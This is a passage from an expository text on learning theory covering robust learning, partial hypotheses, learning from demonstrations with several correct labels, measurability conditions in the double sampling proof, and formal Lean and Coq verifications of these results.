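1. By the ordinary double sampling theorem, there is a number n of order d with the following property. For any distribution over perturbed inputs, some n of them are enough that every hypothesis in H consistent with them has an error below 1/3. A robust ERM trained on the original versions of these n inputs returns such a hypothesis.
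2. Train the robust ERM on every set of n training examples. This gives a finite list of at most C(m,n) hypotheses.
3. Group the perturbed inputs by their correct labels and by how the listed hypotheses label them. There are finitely many groups, even if there are infinitely many perturbations.
4. Run a boosting algorithm on the groups. It produces a vote in which at least 5/9 of the hypotheses are right about every perturbation of every training input.
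5. Draw a smaller number of voters at random. Here Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem applies with the roles reversed, because the hypotheses are now the sample and the inputs are the rules. On the order of d* voters are enough to change each proportion by less than 1/18, so the majority is still right everywhere. The number d* is the VC dimension with inputs and hypotheses exchanged.
6. The vote depends on only about d·d* training examples, so the compression bound applies.

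The sample size is of order (d·d*/ε)ln(d·d*/ε) + ln(1/δ)/ε. Since d* can be almost 2^(d+1), the sample size may be exponential in d. The proof uses double sampling twice, but never applies it to the robust errors.

A finite VC dimension is sufficient here but not necessary. If H contains every possible rule and U(x) contains all inputs, only the two constant rules can be robust, and one labelled example is enough to choose between them.

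### Rules that are undefined on some inputs

A partial hypothesis, such as a linear rule that abstains near its boundary, makes no prediction on some inputs. We count a missing prediction as an error. The target must be defined wherever D has positive probability.

Suppose that, for every finite set of grades, H contains a rule that predicts a pass for grades in the set and is undefined elsewhere. The VC dimension is 0, because no rule predicts a fail. Let D be uniform on a million grades, all of which pass. The rule defined only on the grades in S makes no training errors, but it is undefined for almost every new student. So the uniform guarantee fails, although always predicting a pass would make no errors.

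The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits only the number of complete patterns, so it does not apply. If we include blanks, this class produces all 2^(2m) patterns on a pool of distinct grades. We also can't restrict the union bound to hypotheses that are defined on the whole pool, because the hypothesis h_S in the ghost sample lemma may be undefined on S′.

The one-inclusion graph algorithm from the previous section avoids this problem because the target is defined on all m + 1 points. The algorithm can therefore ignore incomplete patterns, and its average error is still at most d/(m + 1).

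### Many labels and several correct answers

The earlier example with a different label for every subset of inputs showed that a class with many labels can be learnable even though some ERM learners fail. With two labels, the VC dimension determines both whether a class is learnable and whether the uniform guarantee holds. With many labels, a class can be learnable without the uniform guarantee, and *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) concludes that learners in general cannot rely on uniform convergence. It finds the same kind of result for sequences that an adversary chooses. The uniform law holds exactly when the sequential Rademacher complexity tends to 0, and the sequential graph dimension controls how fast that complexity shrinks.

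*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to tasks such as proving a theorem, where any valid proof is acceptable. Each input has a set of at most ℓ correct labels, and the learner must return only one. The training data may include the whole set or only one correct label, called a demonstration.

Demonstrations can leave out what the learner needs to know. In one example with three labels, every hypothesis but one makes label 1 correct for every input, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the input. Under the remaining hypothesis, 2 and 3 are correct for every input and 1 never is. Seeing all the correct labels for a single input reveals whether 1 is correct, and then a constant prediction is always right.

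Now suppose the demonstrations never show the label 1, so the learner sees an arbitrary sequence of 2s and 3s, which is possible in both cases. Let q be the probability that it predicts 1 for a new input. Its chance of error is q if the target is the exceptional hypothesis and (1 − q)/2 on average otherwise, because the correct label besides 1 could equally be 2 or 3. The larger of these two error probabilities is at least 1/3 for every q.

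The intersection of several hypotheses assigns to each input the labels that all of them accept, and is undefined where they have no label in common. Intersections can therefore be partial even when every hypothesis in the class is total. In general, a class is learnable from demonstrations in the realisable case if and only if the intersections of at most ℓ + 1 of its hypotheses are learnable from full sets. In the example, intersecting the exceptional hypothesis with the others gives every possible assignment of 2s and 3s, a class that no learner can learn.

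Learning from demonstrations can also require much more data. Ignoring logarithms, a learnable class with finitely many labels needs at most on the order of 1/ε^ℓ demonstrations, compared with 1/ε full sets, and for some classes the exponent ℓ is necessary. For ℓ = 2 and ε = 0.05, 1/ε^ℓ is 400 and 1/ε is 20.

For full sets and finitely many labels, Hanneke and colleagues generalise the Natarajan dimension, the counterpart of the VC dimension for classes with more than two labels. Their learners start from a rule that is given n inputs in advance and makes a number of mistakes that grows only logarithmically in n. With infinitely many labels and ℓ of at least 2, a finite value of the natural extension of the DS dimension (the usual multiclass dimension) is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning. They replace it with a "packed dimension", which requires many disjoint groups of at most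 ℓ + 1 hypotheses with no common label. If there is no fixed limit on the number of correct labels, no dimension that depends only on finite subclasses can determine which classes are learnable.

### Bad events without a probability

Probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets. The bad event is a union over all hypotheses in H. A countable union of measurable sets is always measurable, but an uncountable one need not be.

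Blumer and colleagues give an example in which this invalidates the theorem. It uses the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. If it is true, we can order the numbers between 0 and 1 so that every nonempty set of them has a first element and only countably many numbers come before any one of them. For each number x, let the class contain the hypothesis that labels x and every number after it 1, and all earlier numbers 0. Also include the hypothesis that labels everything 0. Let D be uniform, and let the all-0 hypothesis be the target.

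These hypotheses are thresholds in an unusual order, so the VC dimension is 1 and there are only n + 1 patterns on n points. A learner that gives the label 1 to every number after all of its training examples makes no training errors. But only countably many numbers don't get the label 1, and together they have probability 0, so the learner's true error is 1 however large the sample.

One training example x and one ghost example y are enough to show what goes wrong. The event C happens if some hypothesis labels x 0 and y 1, that is, if x comes before y in the order. If we fix x, almost every y comes after it, so the probability is 1. If we fix y, only countably many x come before it, so the probability is 0. By symmetry, it should be 1/2. These three values disagree, so C has no probability. The ghost sample lemma fixes S first, while the random split treats the two halves symmetrically,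 so the two steps no longer refer to the same quantity.

Blumer and colleagues therefore require a class to be "well behaved", which means that the events in the proof are measurable. They also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check, called universal separability. H satisfies it if H has a countable subclass such that, for every hypothesis in H, some sequence from the subclass eventually agrees with the hypothesis at each input. For the teacher's thresholds, the rational ones are enough, because we can approach any threshold from below through rational numbers. Rectangles and half-spaces also satisfy the condition. A class can be well behaved without satisfying it, and one example is the class of rules that each give the label 1 to a single real number. A sequence of these rules can converge to another one only by eventually being equal to it, so no countable subclass is enough.

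### Events that are measurable up to probability zero

Krapp and Wirth recently required the largest gap between the errors on S and S′ to be a Borel measurable function of the two samples. Borel sets are those we can build from intervals by countably many unions, intersections and complements. Gupta (2026) weakens the measurability requirement, since the proof only uses the probability of the bad event. For this, it is enough that the event differs from a Borel set only within a set of probability zero, a property called null measurability.

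The bad event is null-measurable for nearly every class that we can describe by parameters, such as the weights of a network. Suppose the label of x under parameter θ is a Borel function of θ and x together, and the target is measurable too. Then the set of all triples (θ, S, S′) for which the hypothesis has a large gap between its errors on S and S′ is Borel. The bad event is the set of pairs (S, S′) for which such a θ exists, so it is the projection of this set onto the pairs. Projections of Borel sets are not always Borel, but by a classical theorem they are null-measurable under every probability distribution.

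Gupta gives an example where the two conditions differ. Let A be a set of real numbers that is the projection of a Borel set but is not itself Borel. Such sets exist without extra axioms. The class contains the all-0 rule, which is the target, and, for each a in A, the rule that labels only a 1. With one training example x and one ghost example y, the bad event for ε = 1 is that y is in A and x differs from y. This event is not Borel. If it were, fixing x at a number outside A would leave only the condition that y is in A, so A would be Borel too. The event still has a probability under every D, so the double sampling proof is valid.

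The weaker condition also holds when we combine classes that satisfy it. For example, we might take one rule from each of three classes and use the third rule to decide, for each student, which of the other two makes the prediction. If all three classes have parameters of the kind described, so does the combined class. It is an open question whether the theorem extends to non-measurable targets.

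### What computers have checked

Computer-checked proofs must state such conditions explicitly. FLT_Proofs' *Symmetrization and Ghost Sample Infrastructure*, part of Gupta's Lean library, proves the whole double sampling argument for two labels, including Hoeffding's inequality, the ghost sample lemma for m ≥ 2 ln 2/ε², the bound on the number of patterns and the final bound 4Π(2m)e^(−ε²m/8).

The library states the random split for any finite collection of transformations that preserve the probability distribution. If, for every outcome, at most a fraction B of the transformations map it into an event, then the event has probability at most B. Permutations of the pool and swaps within pairs are special cases. The event only has to be null-measurable.

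The bad event may not be measurable even though each sample has only finitely many patterns, because the set of samples on which some hypothesis produces a given pattern may itself not be measurable. The example with the continuum hypothesis has only n + 1 patterns, and measurability still fails. The notes in the file also contain a mistaken argument that the event is measurable because it is a finite union of measurable sets. The theorem in the file avoids this mistake by explicitly assuming null measurability.

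A verified theorem can still be weak. To go from the final bound to a guarantee with failure probability δ, the library requires at least

(16e(d + 1)/ε²)^(d+1)/δ

examples. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 6 · 10^52, whereas solving the same bound numerically gave 89,880. The file's last theorem, which concludes that a finite VC dimension implies learnability, also assumes that every possible labelling of the inputs is measurable. This can hold for a countable set of inputs, but not for real numbers with their usual measurable sets. The bound before it requires this only of the hypotheses and the one target.

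Sonoda and colleagues' Lean proof of the version in expectation first treats countably many hypotheses, then extends the result to uncountable classes whose parameter space has a countable dense subset, meaning one that comes arbitrarily close to every parameter. For this extension, the prediction at each input must change continuously with the parameter, and so must the true average. The second condition does not follow from the first alone, so they also assume a common bound on all the functions and a technical condition on the parameter space. They could not find this combination of conditions as a single lemma in the textbooks. Linear predictions satisfy the conditions, but the teacher's 0-or-1 thresholds do not, because the prediction for a student jumps when the threshold passes the student's grade. For these we have to use the countable version with rational thresholds.

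Earlier projects covered special cases. In 2019 Bagnall and Stewart verified a bound for finite classes in the proof assistant Coq. In 2021 Tassarotti and colleagues verified in Lean that threshold rules are PAC learnable. They had to prove that the learner's choice is a measurable function of the sample, which textbooks usually assume.

*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) presents a much larger library of about 30,000 lines. Humans planned the proofs and AI agents wrote them, in about 500 hours of supervised work. The library covers Dudley's entropy integral and concentration inequalities for Gaussian variables, and applies them to regression. The work exposed assumptions about measurability and integrability that textbooks leave out, and places where textbooks treat "always" and "with probability one" as the same.
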